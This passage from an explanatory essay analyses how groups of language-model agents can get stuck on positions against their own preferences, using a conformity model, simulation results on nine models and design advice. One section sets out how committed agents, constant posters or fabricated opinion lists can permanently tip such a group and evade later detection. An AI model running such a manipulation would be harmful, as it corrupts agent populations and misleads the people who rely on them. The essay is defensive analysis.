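where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β* measures conformity, meaning how strongly the agent reacts to the majority. The number *h* is its built-in preference, which is positive if it favours A. The preference works like extra votes. If *h* is 0.2, the agent treats an even split as if 60% of the others supported A.

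With *β* at 2 and *h* at 0.2, an agent chooses A 69% of the time when the group is evenly split, but only 4% of the time when everyone else supports B. A group of such agents could get stuck on B, although each of them prefers A. The strongest preference that a group can have and still get stuck follows from the formula in four steps:

1. If every agent chooses A with probability *P*, the group's new lean is 2*P* − 1 on average, which equals tanh *β*(*m* + *h*). The group stays where it is if this matches its current lean, so *m* = tanh *β*(*m* + *h*).
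2. Suppose the agents prefer A, but the group leans towards B by an amount *x*, so that *m* = −*x*. The condition becomes *x* = tanh *β*(*x* − *h*).
3. Solving for *h* gives *h* = *x* − artanh(*x*)/*β*, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This is the preference for A that a lean of *x* towards B exactly balances.
4. The trapping threshold is the largest value this expression can take, because no lean can hold back a stronger preference. The expression peaks where its slope, 1 − 1/(*β*(1 − *x*²)), is zero, which happens at *x* = √(1 − 1/*β*).

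Writing *s* for √(1 − 1/*β*), the threshold is

*h*_c = *s* − artanh(*s*)/*β*

A group can get stuck only if *β* is above 1 and its preference is weaker than *h*_c. Because *h*_c rises with *β*, from 0.27 when *β* is 2 to 0.43 when *β* is 3, groups whose agents conform more need a stronger preference to avoid getting stuck.

In the example, *h* is 0.2, which is below the threshold of 0.27. If more than about 72% of the agents start out supporting B, the group tends to settle with about 94% supporting B. If fewer do, nearly everyone ends up supporting A. With *h* at 0.3, the group returns to A from any starting point.

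A test of a single agent could easily miss this difference. When everyone else supports B, an agent with *h* at 0.3 chooses A 6% of the time, compared with 4% for an agent with *h* at 0.2. Telling these rates apart reliably would take about 2,000 trials of each agent. But in a group of agents with *h* at 0.3, the slightly more frequent dissent makes B a little less dominant, which encourages more dissent, and this continues until the group recovers.

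### Nine models and a hundred choices

De Marzo and colleagues estimated *β* and *h* for nine language models on 100 pairs of positions. Most pairs were political or social, but a few were choices such as tea or coffee. More than 60% of the pairs were below the trapping threshold for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

They then checked the predictions by simulation. For each model, they took 20 random pairs of positions and started ten groups with 95% of the agents supporting the position that the model did not prefer. The threshold correctly separated the pairs on which groups kept that position from those on which they moved to the preferred one. As in Hu's groups that started mostly wrong, the starting point could determine the outcome. When Gemma agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", evenly split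 groups always moved to self-identification. If 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some groups ended up on each side, and if 90% did, nearly all groups stayed with it.

Temporary pressure can have the same lasting effect. On the pair about gender and sex, the researchers added 35 committed agents to a group of 50 ordinary ones, and the group switched. When the committed agents left, the ordinary ones kept their new position. None of them remembered the earlier rounds, but each saw that most of the others held that position, and conformed. On renewable energy, where the preference was above the threshold, the group returned to its original position once the committed agents left, even when there had been 225 of them.

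This makes an attack hard to detect afterwards. The agents that caused the change are gone, and when tested alone, every remaining agent may still give the position it prefers. An attacker may not need many agents, because ordinary agents respond to the opinions they see rather than to the group's true membership. A few agents that post constantly, or a fabricated list of opinions, could look like a majority.

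De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when its position goes against its members' built-in preference. Such a position need not be harmful, since people reasonably disagree on many of these questions and the preference itself may be mistaken. The models answered with their reasoning switched off or set to a minimum. Reasoning reduced conformity in other experiments, so models that reason before answering may be harder to trap in such a position.

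The S-shaped curve held for five prompts and for groups of 20 to 500 agents. The values of *β* and *h* varied, however, so a change of wording could move a pair across the threshold. Preferences also tended to weaken as groups grew, which would make larger groups easier to trap. Larger models tended to conform more than smaller ones from the same family, though the difference was pronounced in only one of the three families tested.

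### Choosing what agents should prefer

The threshold suggests how a designer could block harmful positions without blocking useful conventions, although De Marzo and colleagues did not test this. For this to work, agents should have only weak preferences between harmless options, such as driving on the left or the right. As long as *β* is above 1, a group can settle on either side and stay there, and newcomers can adopt the existing convention. If agents preferred the left by more than the threshold, a group in France would drift to the left even if they all started on the right.

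When one option is harmful, such as deceiving customers, agents should prefer the acceptable option by clearly more than the threshold. Identifying these choices requires the earlier test of who gains and who loses when a whole group changes its rule.

Reducing conformity on every question would be a worse solution. If *β* is 1 or lower, the group can't get stuck on any position, but agents without a built-in preference will stay near an even split and never agree on which side of the road to drive on. Giving agents a strong preference only on important questions protects the group on those questions and still lets it coordinate on others.

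A designer can estimate both numbers by showing an agent groups with different leans and recording its choices. The formula implies that the log-odds of choosing A are

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = 2*β*(*m* + *h*)

The agent that chooses A 69% of the time when the group is evenly split has log-odds of 0.8 of choosing A. When everyone else supports B, its log-odds are −3.2. The difference of 4 equals 2*β*, so *β* is 2, and *h* is 0.8 divided by 2*β*, or 0.2. In practice, the designer would measure the agent's choices at more than two group leans and fit a curve.

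The threshold is also easy to check by measuring how often an agent chooses the acceptable option in an evenly split group. This rate has to exceed about 74% when *β* is 2 and about 93% when *β* is 3. A preference that protects one model may therefore be too weak for a successor that conforms more, so the designer should repeat the test with every new model.

The designer should follow these estimates with tests of the whole population, at its real size and on its real network. One test can start the group in the harmful position and check whether it recovers. Another can add committed agents at the hubs, then remove them and check whether the group returns to its earlier position. Running the naming game with harmless options would show whether conventions still form.

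The threshold applies to agents that lose nothing by disagreeing, and it is probably too low for agents that do. A junior agent that rejects the 9/1 custom in the windfall game loses its only unit, so a preference for equal shares would have to outweigh that loss as well as the influence of the majority. Agents that reject a norm enforced with sanctions also face a loss.

### Resistance and reform

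If designers make agents resist committed minorities, the population may also be harder to reform when a minority is right. Centola, quoted in Research Live's *Tip the balance*, welcomes tipping points because they mean that a few more people joining the cause could eliminate sexism from an office culture.

Whether they do depends on the source of the resistance. De Marzo and colleagues extend their model to groups that include committed agents. Ordinary agents count these committed agents as part of the majority or minority they see. Solving the model's equations for a few cases gives the number of committed agents needed for every 100 ordinary ones. The agents prefer A when *h* is above zero.

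| Conformity *β* | Preference *h* | Needed to move the group from A to B | Needed to move the group from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 40 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 54 | None |

Raising conformity from 2 to 3 makes the group harder to move in both directions, so the objection is correct about resistance that comes from conformity. A built-in preference for A makes the group harder to move away from A but easier to bring back. With *h* at 0.2, corrupting the group takes ten times as many committed agents as reforming it. With *h* at 0.3, the group reforms without any committed agents.

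Results from the naming game give some support for this pattern. Passaro and colleagues tested 44 combinations of model and word pair in groups where everyone could interact. In 34 of them, overturning the word that groups preferred took a larger committed minority than overturning the other word.

The objection remains serious if the preference is wrong. In the last row, reformers who argued for B would need 54 committed agents for every 100 ordinary ones, and the group would return to A as soon as they left. The only lasting remedy would be to change the preference, for example by retraining the agents. That is easier with artificial agents than with people, but it leaves reform to whoever controls the training, and they may not notice the mistake or may benefit from it.

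This is a good reason for designers to reserve preferences above the threshold for a few harms they are sure about, as Brennan and colleagues recommend for outright prohibitions. On disputed questions, a weaker preference lets a committed minority change the group permanently, though the wrong minority might do so.

Protecting the hubs has a similar trade-off, because reformers also need fewer committed agents when those agents hold well-connected positions. A designer who closes those positions to outsiders should give people who object to a convention another way to reach the whole population, such as a channel that every agent reads and no single owner controls.
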